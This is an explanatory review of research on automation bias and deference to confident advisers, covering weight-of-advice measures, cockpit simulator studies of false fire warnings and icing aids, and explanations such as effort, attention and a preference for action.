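# Automation bias and deference to confident voices in decisions under pressure

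## What is automation bias, and how is deference measured?

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the available information. Similarly, people often defer to whoever sounds most confident. In Britain, a faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, observe that users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, preferring to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. In a laboratory study of deference to confidence, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They gave more weight to advisers who stated higher confidence on average,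 whether or not those advisers were more accurate.

### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on highly automated cockpits. *Automation bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, applies the term to errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. By this definition, a pilot who checks a wrong display against the other instruments and still agrees with it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias, because the display did not replace the pilot's own checking. Looser definitions are common. Kahn and her co-authors, for instance, describe a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which does not specify how much reliance is too much.

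The machine is usually a decision aid, which is any system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the final decision. Relying on it can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong instruction or advice despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire, even though the engine's gauges read normal.

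Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested whether people make more omission errors with an automated aid than without one. In the study, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

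The participants were students doing a dull task with nothing at stake, so the rates would probably be different in a cockpit. The comparison between the groups is still solid because both faced identical events. The students also deferred to the aid even though they put its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%, which suggests that people don't have to think a machine is infallible to defer to it.

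Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, whereas automation bias concerns the decisions people make. An operator can be complacent for a whole shift without making an error if the machine happens to work. Someone can also make a commission error without being complacent, by looking straight at the aid and acting promptly on what it shows. Omission errors are harder to classify. A student who missed a gauge in Skitka's task may have stopped looking at it, or may have taken the lack of an alert from the aid as evidence that all was well, and the missed button press looks the same either way. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks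 compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

### Counting overturned answers

To say that advice misled someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have answered alone. The direct way to find out is to ask the same question before and after the advice. A change from a correct answer to a wrong one is called a negative consultation, and a change from a wrong answer to a correct one is called a positive consultation.

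In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias among 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 assisted answers, 67 moved across that threshold to agree with the program. Twenty-nine of these changed from wrong to right (positive consultations) and 38 from right to wrong (negative consultations). Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as 38 out of 560, about 7%.

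The 7% is a share of all 560 answers, including those on images that the program got right or that the expert had already got wrong alone. A negative consultation could not occur in either case. A rate calculated only over the cases where the expert was right and the program wrong would be higher, and it would better measure how well experts resist bad advice. The 7% measures how often the harm occurs when experts work with this particular program, and it would change with a better or worse one.

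The two rounds were two weeks apart, and people who judge the same image twice sometimes disagree with themselves even without advice. Nobody in the study did a second round unaided, so some of the 38 may reflect inconsistency rather than deference.

With a cut-off, a small move from 26% to 24% counts as a changed answer, but a larger one from 80% to 40% does not. In this study, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the program than without it. When they had no time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The method also misses most omission errors, because someone who has recorded a first answer has already looked at the case.

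### The weight of advice

Where answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0, and adopting the advice would give 1. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39, so people in these experiments stayed closer, on average, to their own first estimate than to the advice.

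The formula divides by zero when the first estimate and the advice are the same. This is rare in some tasks. In one study reported in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, it affected 0.67% of observations. When the two are close but not equal, a small change in the final answer can produce a large weight. If the first estimate is 59 and the advice 60, a final answer of 61 gives a weight of 2. Zonca and colleagues left out trials on which the two judgements were less than five degrees apart, reasoning that participants would probably have seen them as nearly the same answer. The formula also misses some automation bias. A doctor whose own estimate matches the machine's may stop looking for further evidence, which is the substitution that defines automation bias, without changing the estimate.

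The weight is negative for people who move away from the advice and above 1 for those who overshoot it. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that clipping treats people who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it, which biases the average towards finding that people take advice. Other researchers change the formula. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances and caps the result at 1. Rosbach and colleagues use a normalised version, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, the versions compare as follows.

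| Final estimate | Standard formula | Clipped to 0–1 | Absolute, ceiling of 1 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

All four versions give the same result when a person's final estimate falls between their first estimate and the advice, as most people's does. Outside that range, the results differ. The absolute version gives the same score to someone who moves away from the advice to 30 as to someone who moves halfway toward it.

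An average can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who copy it and seven who ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* raises this caution about the whole line of research. The difference matters for safety because three people copying a badly wrong number is a different hazard from ten people each moving partway toward it.

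### Confidence, rank and majority

Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker claims or appears to be. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who says "80% sure" about each of ten answers is well calibrated if eight are right and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only five are.

An adviser's confidence can be well calibrated on average and still be useless for a single decision. Suppose two advisers each answer seven questions out of ten correctly. One says she is 70% sure every time. The other says 85% on the seven she gets right and 35% on the three she gets wrong, which also averages 70%. Only the second adviser's confidence helps a listener judge which answers to trust. Zonca and colleagues call this property metacognitive sensitivity.

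The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign that they are right. It works well when more confident speakers are also more accurate. In the dots experiment, the researchers separated confidence from accuracy by including an adviser who matched the participant's own accuracy but stated confidence 20 points higher. An adviser's average confidence therefore carried no information about accuracy, and it was sensible to discount it. Participants instead responded to a point of extra average confidence about as strongly as to a point of extra accuracy (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.29).

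Outside the laboratory, a confident speaker usually also has rank or the support of a majority. Deferring to rank means following a person because of their position, and conforming means following a view because most of the group holds it. If a senior surgeon on a ward round firmly announces a diagnosis and four juniors nod, a fifth who stops voicing her doubts may be responding to the surgeon's firm tone, the surgeon's power over her career or the four nods, and an observer cannot tell which. She may also still think the surgeon is wrong, since rank can make people obey without persuading them. Her final answer on a form would not show whether she was persuaded.

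An experiment can separate these by varying one and holding the others constant. The dots experiment involved neither rank nor a majority, since participants dealt with one adviser at a time and knew it was artificial. Most research on the weight of advice is similar. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people dealt with their advisers through a computer, and they met face to face in only two. We can therefore learn much from this research about how information persuades people, but rather little about how a boss does.

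Deference to a machine is distinct from following a crowd. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants gave an algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than a crowd's, in an analysis that accounted for accuracy. A machine can also be the confident voice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured text from a generative model conveys more confidence than the underlying output warrants. The review considers this plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

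### When deference pays

None of these measures shows by itself that anyone has behaved foolishly. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, their average will usually beat either one, so researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 on the advice as the rational benchmark. When one source is better, it should get more weight. For unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weight on the advice is the person's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Someone whose typical error is 20, advised by a source whose typical error is 10, should put a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8 on the advice, even though moving that far would look gullible.

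The experiments bear this out. Skitka's students made all those omission and commission errors and still responded correctly to more events with the aid than without it, 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 where it was incorrect. If people kept reacting in the same way, such a system would raise overall accuracy so long as it was right in slightly more than a quarter of cases. For the students in that study, who lost 9.6 points to wrong feedback and gained 13.0 from correct feedback, the break-even point is about 42%. (Both figures treat all errors as equally costly, which in medicine they are not.)

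Too little deference also leads to errors. When Zonca and colleagues paired people with an adviser 20 points more accurate than themselves, the participants improved by 16 points but finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it.

Weight of advice alone is therefore weak evidence of either bias or good judgement. Good judgement means relying on a source more when it is right than when it is wrong. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested high quality and 32% towards those whose description suggested low quality. They conclude that perceived quality uniquely predicted the weight and actual accuracy did not. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the combined analysis. Rosbach and colleagues examined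 the question more directly by comparing cases in which the program's estimate was better or worse than the expert's own. Poor advice still influenced the experts, though less than good advice did.

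## What do pilots do when cockpit automation is wrong?

In simulators, pilots often follow automation that is wrong, even when other instruments show the error. The evidence comes from a few experiments, most of them small. The best-known figures from the earliest one are based on eight crews.

### Electronic checklists and a damaged engine

Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center compared two computerised checklists with the paper ones that airline crews work through before take-off and in emergencies (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*). With the manual version, a pilot touched each item on a screen, and the computer then checked whether the crew had done it. With the automatic version, the computer checked the whole list at once and showed completed items in green, so the pilots dealt only with the roughly 30% of items that were incomplete or that the computer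 could not sense. Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline trained for a day and then flew a four-leg trip in the simulator, with four crews using each kind of checklist.

On the last leg, the researchers simulated a bird strike just after take-off from San Francisco. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, but no other instrument indicated a fire. Both engines had lost power, but the right one was much worse. It produced very little thrust, and its gauges read low. The crews had to work out what had happened and return to land. Some shut down the left engine, which was working better.

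Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined crews' decisions about whether to shut down an engine. Aviation Today, a trade publication, later reported that 75% of crews with the automatic checklist shut one down, compared with 25% of crews with paper. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), which studied the same video recordings, reports that three of the four crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine, as did two of the four with the manual version and one of the four with paper. One of the three automatic-checklist crews restarted the engine immediately. The automatic and paper groups together had four shutdowns among eight crews, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three to one about half the time (34 of the 70 possible arrangements).

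It is also unclear whether the automatic-checklist crews flew worse overall. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout rated their communication and decision-making highest, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.88 for the paper crews. His ratings for the emergency alone showed no significant difference between those two groups. Two former airline captains watched the videos afterwards and gave nearly everyone a 3, so their ratings didn't distinguish the groups. Segal adds that landing quickly is arguably the right response to a bird strike just after take-off, and five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists. Shutting down the better engine was still a mistake, but with twelve crews, the ranking of the checklists depends on the measure used.

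Perhaps more usefully, Mosier and her co-authors found that crews discussed fewer items of information as the checklist became more automated. They conclude that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it leads them to rely on the state it displays instead of looking at the system itself. They give the same warning about crews who carry out emergency steps from memory, without a computer. On this account, any procedure that lets a crew act without looking at the system carries this danger, whether or not it is computerised.

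Boorman (2001) lists mistakes that crews can make with paper checklists and that electronic ones can prevent: choosing the wrong checklist for a fault, leaving one unfinished, following the wrong branch, or forgetting a step put off until landing. A fair comparison of the two formats would count these errors too, but crews have little opportunity to make most of them in just one engine emergency.

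### A fire warning that nothing else confirmed

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment with 25 pilots of highly automated airliners. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At several points the automation failed without an alert, and the pilots could detect the failure only from the other instruments. They missed about 55% of these failures.

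During the flights, the engine indication and crew alerting system, which displays warnings about the engines, also gave a false fire warning. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire, and none supported the warning. Every pilot shut down the engine, or "virtually all" of them according to Aviation Today. Yet the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain why they shut it down.

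When pilots described how they had decided, 67% remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. These false memories may help explain why pilots acted on the message even though they knew it was not enough by itself. The experiment does not show when the memories formed. A pilot may have expected the other signs so strongly that he believed at the time that he had seen them, or he may have acted on the message alone and filled in the missing evidence later, while explaining his decision. If the memory formed at the time, a reminder to check other instruments would do little good, because the pilot would think he had already checked.

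Either way, the finding is a problem for accident investigators who rely on interviews, because a pilot could sincerely report having confirmed a warning when no other evidence supported it. It also casts doubt on studies that ask people how they use automation instead of watching them use it.

The false fire warning illustrates a change in the pilot's job. Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots in automated cockpits must reach accurate judgements mainly by checking whether the available information is consistent, which takes analysis more than intuition. A fire warning conflicts with normal engine readings, but the pilot notices the conflict only by looking at both.

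The experimenters also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. With only 25 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and professional pilots may feel accountable whatever an experimenter says to them. In a later analysis, the experimenters found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They looked for this pattern only after the main comparison had shown no significant effect, which weakens the evidence. A careful pilot might also both feel accountable and check more without the feeling causing the checking.

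A larger gap is that every pilot had the automation, and busy pilots might have missed some of the same failures without it. To find out how many misses the automation caused, researchers had to present the same events to people who did not have it.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka and her colleagues made that comparison with the 80 students described earlier. Each student sat alone at a computer with a screen divided into quarters.

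- In the top right quarter, a target circle drifted about continuously. The student used a joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task took the most steady attention.
- In the bottom right quarter, a pink square crept across a map. Each time it reached a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the button of the matching colour, as if radioing the aircraft's position.
- In the bottom left quarter, four gauges moved up and down. When one entered its red zone, the student pressed that gauge's button. When three entered together, the student pressed a reset button instead. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds, and the chance to respond was gone.
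- In the top left quarter, half the students saw messages from the automated aid, which announced each event and recommended a response. The other half did the same work without it.

After two five-minute practice flights with feedback, each student flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. These contained 100 events: 22 on the map, 22 involving three gauges and 56 involving one. The aid was silent for six events and gave wrong instructions for six others, with these failures spread evenly across the three kinds of event. It got 88 of the 100 events fully right, although its reliability was 94% counting only the silences or only the wrong instructions.

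Students with the aid missed 2.44 unannounced events on average, against 0.18 without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in that analysis, 38 followed at least one wrong instruction and 46% followed five or all six, so a few gullible students don't explain the average.

Skitka writes in her discussion that students with the aid responded to the six unannounced events with 65% accuracy, but they missed 2.44 on average, which implies 59%. The 65% is probably a slip, since it matches the share of wrong instructions that students followed (3.92 out of 6). Aviation Today reports 65% for the wrong instructions followed and 41% for the events missed.

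The aid still raised the students' overall score, and splitting the events by whether it was right shows where they gained and lost.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. Each failure did roughly four times as much harm as each success did good. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but missing a radio call matters much less than shutting down a healthy engine.

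In the table, students without the aid were right on 82% of the ordinary events but on nearly 99% of the other twelve, although the distinction between the two sets should not have mattered to them. Scoring probably explains part of the difference. On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any response as a success, even the wrong button, because it showed that the student had noticed something. The same rule applied to both groups, so the gap between 2.44 and 0.18 misses still reflects the aid, but the share of events that unaided people would normally catch is less certain.

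The students with the aid found the work just as difficult, reported just as much effort, and tracked the moving target no better than the others did, so the aid did not simply free them to concentrate on the joystick at the expense of the gauges. Another group of students made the same kinds of errors in a second experiment on the same task. These 144 students, some of them in two-person crews, missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions.

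### Wrong advice about ice

In the student task, students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right. A pilot dealing with icing may have no clear reading to check against. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to build an aid that would measure how ice was affecting an aircraft in flight. The team first surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. That method fails at night, and pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

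The location of the ice matters because wing stalls and tail stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. Ice can cause either kind of stall by making the airflow break away from the surface. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. To recover from a tail stall, the pilot pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

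Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how pilots would use automated advice about ice on their aircraft. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The displays were right 70% of the time.

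Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. With correct advice the rate fell to 18%, and with wrong advice it rose to 89%. If the aid was right on 70% of the approaches that mattered, these figures imply an overall stall rate of about 39%, so the pilots would have been safer without it. At the same stall rates, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate.

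Not all of that 89% is automation bias in the strict sense. A pilot with a few ambiguous cues and very little time has some reason to follow an aid that is usually right, whereas the pilots with the false fire warning had five other indicators to check. Still, pilots without an aid avoided a stall on 70% of approaches, evidently with help from the feel of the aircraft and their other instruments, and the pilots given wrong advice had the same cues. Wrong advice did the most damage in icing conditions the pilots did not know well, where they would also have had the most trouble recognising that it was wrong.

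Wrong information from a cockpit aid did more damage when it came as a command than as a status report. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is plausible, because a pilot who is told only where the ice is must still think about what to do, and may notice in the process that something does not fit. Bragg and his colleagues added an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a prompt command might be worth the risk of an occasional wrong one.

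Pilots might also cope better with wrong advice if they knew when to doubt it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches, again with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Such reversals matter because a pilot who follows wrong advice at first may still recover by noticing that the aircraft is getting worse and changing the response.

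### How far the results carry over to airline flying

Pilots in the 1998 experiment did no better than Skitka's students. They missed 55% of unannounced failures, compared with 41% for the students, and all of them obeyed the false fire warning, whereas the students followed 65% of wrong instructions. The tasks were too different to rank the two groups, but the results give no evidence that experience protects people from automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise found the bias in both novices and experts.

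Skitka's students met twelve automation failures in 67 minutes, a far higher rate than in airline equipment. People who have just seen an aid fail have a reason to check it, so the experiments may overstate how much pilots check equipment that has worked well for years. But pilots also expect emergencies in simulators, since practising them is a major use of simulators. They may shut down an engine more quickly after a fire warning there than on a routine flight, in which case the experiments would overstate the danger.

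The absence of real danger could also affect the results in either direction. A needless engine shutdown is harmless in a simulator, but in the air it removes half the thrust of a twin-engined aircraft. A pilot aware of that might check again before acting, though fear of a real fire could just as well hurry him. The crews in the 1992 study also had only a day to learn a new simulator and new checklists, so their errors may partly reflect unfamiliarity, which would fade with use.

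The type of error an aid makes also matters. Users learn something different from an aid that often raises false alarms than from one that often fails to warn them, and a single reliability figure such as 94% doesn't separate the two kinds of error. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines this difference in a simulated drone task, where people had to avoid collisions with the help of an imperfect aid. In the older pilot experiments, the false fire warning happened only once, so they cannot show whether pilots would have grown sceptical after a second or third.

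Airline pilots also work with colleagues, while those in the 1998 experiment worked alone. Segal recounts a take-off on which a light aircraft ahead distracted the captain. A warning horn sounded because the first officer had changed the trim, the setting that balances the aircraft's nose up or down. The captain, who had not seen the change, misread the horn and began to reduce power. The other two crew members knew why it was sounding and told him it was too late to stop, and the take-off continued safely. The horn was working correctly, but the captain's first reaction was to act on it without knowing what it meant, and a solo simulator flight would have recorded only that reaction.

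Segal took the case from a NASA database of incidents that crews report voluntarily. Such reports can show that a kind of error happens on real flights, but not how often, because many incidents go unreported and nobody counts the flights on which a pilot handled the same situation well.

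## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong?

The pilots who obeyed a false fire warning knew enough not to. Psychologists have offered three main explanations for such lapses. People may follow a machine because it saves effort, because they think its judgement is better than their own, or because they feel it has taken over responsibility for the job.

### Effort, ability and responsibility

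If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when checking is laborious and less when a right answer earns more money. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both predictions by having people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Across five studies with 731 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check, and fewer when a correct answer earned more money. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on hard mazes but not on easy ones, presumably because checking an explanation was much less work than solving a hard maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that deferring to a wrong machine is a choice that depends on effort and reward, not an inevitable flaw in human thinking.

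If the other two explanations are right, people should defer more when they think highly of the machine or feel that it is in charge. Skitka asked the students who had used her monitoring aid about both. Those who said the aid helped them respond accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.59). Those who said it let them off-load responsibility also made more omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66).

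Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which would be strange if people defer because they respect a machine's ability. But her table appears to show the opposite. Errors correlate negatively (between −0.28 and −0.44) with the share of events that students thought the aid had missed or got wrong. If the table is labelled correctly, students who suspected more faults made fewer errors.

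These answers came from 39 students after they had finished the task. A student who had relied on the aid for an hour might well say afterwards that it was responsible for the gauges, even if that feeling had not caused the reliance. The explanations are also compatible with one another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists both mental shortcuts and a belief in the machine's superiority among the causes of automation bias.

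### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers a different explanation, based more on attention than on a desire to defer. On this account, an operator whose aid keeps working gradually pays less attention to the raw information behind its output. Because the aid is usually right, this rarely causes problems, and the habit grows stronger. Complacency and automation bias both result from this loss of attention. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges will miss a fault that the aid doesn't report, and will also miss evidence that a reported fault isn't there.

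The account also predicts that some people will follow a wrong aid after apparently checking it, because people can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. A simple explanation based on laziness does not predict this.

People may not move the attention that an aid frees up to other work. The aid did not improve how well Skitka's students did on the tracking task, so they may have paid less attention overall.

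### Failing to check, or seeing and discounting

Someone who follows a machine's wrong instruction may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the machine more. Making the evidence more prominent would help people who hadn't looked, but would do little for those who had seen it and dismissed it.

Skitka separated the two possibilities with written scenarios that showed people the contrary evidence directly. In the first, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The experimenters confirmed that each student understood the conflict.

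The students then chose which engine to shut down 18 times. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied independently over three levels (50%, 80% and a top level that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others). The nearest airport was either close or far away. A student scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, so someone with no preference between them would average zero.

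The average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable, whether or not an airport was near. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to look for other evidence, and that they do not discount such evidence merely because a computer contradicts it.

The average score was near zero, but individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka takes this as a sign that some students systematically preferred the computer and others the gauges. But the clusters could also consist of students who followed the reliability figures perfectly and showed a preference only in ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, so a student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would score +0.33 (6/18) by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges.

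The scenarios may still understate how much people discount their gauges. Real instruments don't come with a percentage attached, and a student choosing on paper doesn't face a flashing message or a damaged aircraft. The study shows that people can weigh a computer fairly against gauges when someone lays out the evidence for them, but operators rarely have that help.

### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students had to identify each fault and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one. Students had to click on a tank level or flow rate to see it, so the computer's log showed which readings each person had opened.

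The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. Failure to check was not the whole explanation, because eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped some of those readings.

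Students who caught the error slowed down on that fault and spent longer on each reading, as if they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual pace. This suggests that they looked at the readings without really checking them, but they could also have noticed the conflict and quickly decided to trust the aid.

To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.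 Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

Three students remembered the value that the wrong diagnosis implied, which resembles the pilots' false memories. Some of the students may have seen the true value and misremembered it after making their decision, although the questions came almost immediately. Because the numbers are small, the experiment is stronger evidence that people can look at a value without taking it in than of how often this happens.

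Together with the scenarios, these results suggest that consciously discounting contrary evidence is the least common cause of commission errors. Skitka's students had to read the contrary evidence and prove that they understood it, so they could neither skip it nor look at it inattentively. Their choices were then even-handed, as expected under the attentional account. But her conclusion that people fail to check is too narrow, because a person can open every relevant reading without paying attention to what it shows.

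Eye-tracking also suggests that employers can learn little from where staff look about whether they are really checking a system. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and prescribed for a mannequin before and after seeing an AI's advice. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. But the number of fixations had no clear relation to how much the advice changed a doctor's prescription. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real relation, and looking at an AI's advice is different from looking at the evidence against it.

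### A preference for doing something

In most of the older experiments, the aid prompted people to act while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. A pilot who shut down an engine after a false fire warning might have been deferring to the machine, or might have preferred acting to waiting. Skitka's airliner scenario avoided this ambiguity because both sources indicated a shutdown, but of different engines. Her next two scenarios examined it by varying which source prompted action.

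In one study, 69 students imagined driving home at night in a car with a computer that monitored the engine. For half of them, the computer warned of an engine fault and recommended stopping, while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated a fault and the computer found nothing. The average preference between the computer and the gauges was again close to zero (−0.01), but students tended to follow whichever source implied that they should stop. This tendency appeared mainly in a safe neighbourhood and disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous one.

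The last scenario put 61 students in charge of a nuclear reactor. On average, they showed almost no preference between the computer and the gauges (0.04), but they strongly favoured shutting the reactor down. They leaned towards the computer when it indicated a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges did (−0.38). They favoured shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could have released harmful radioactivity.

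Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to alarms of any kind. This cannot explain omission errors, where people do nothing because the aid is silent, or the behavior of the airliner crews who had to choose between two damaged engines.

Skitka calls the preference for action a bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source, but that seems too harsh. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, their errors are independent, and the prior chance of a fault is 50%. If only the computer reports a fault, there is still about a 31% chance that one exists. It could be sensible to cut off electricity to thousands of homes for a few hours to avoid a 31% risk of a radioactive release. Faults are much rarer in a real plant, so the chance would be lower, but acting as if there is a fault can still be safest even when there probably isn't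 one.

### When not checking is reasonable

A person who checked everything a machine did would save little by having the machine. Checking pays on average when

chance of error × chance that a check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

If an aid is wrong 6% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and each uncaught error loses 100 minutes of work, then a check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.9 × 100 = 5.4 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes five minutes but not if it takes six. Someone who skips the six-minute check will occasionally follow the machine when it is wrong, and an investigator who sees only those occasions may call the decision automation bias.

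*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal model in which workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how deeply to check the result. The first checks take little effort because they catch obvious errors, while deeper ones, such as recalculating the answer independently, take progressively more. The model also counts the work of redoing a task after finding an error. If redoing it takes 20 units in the example above, catching the error saves only 80, and the check is worth about 4.3.

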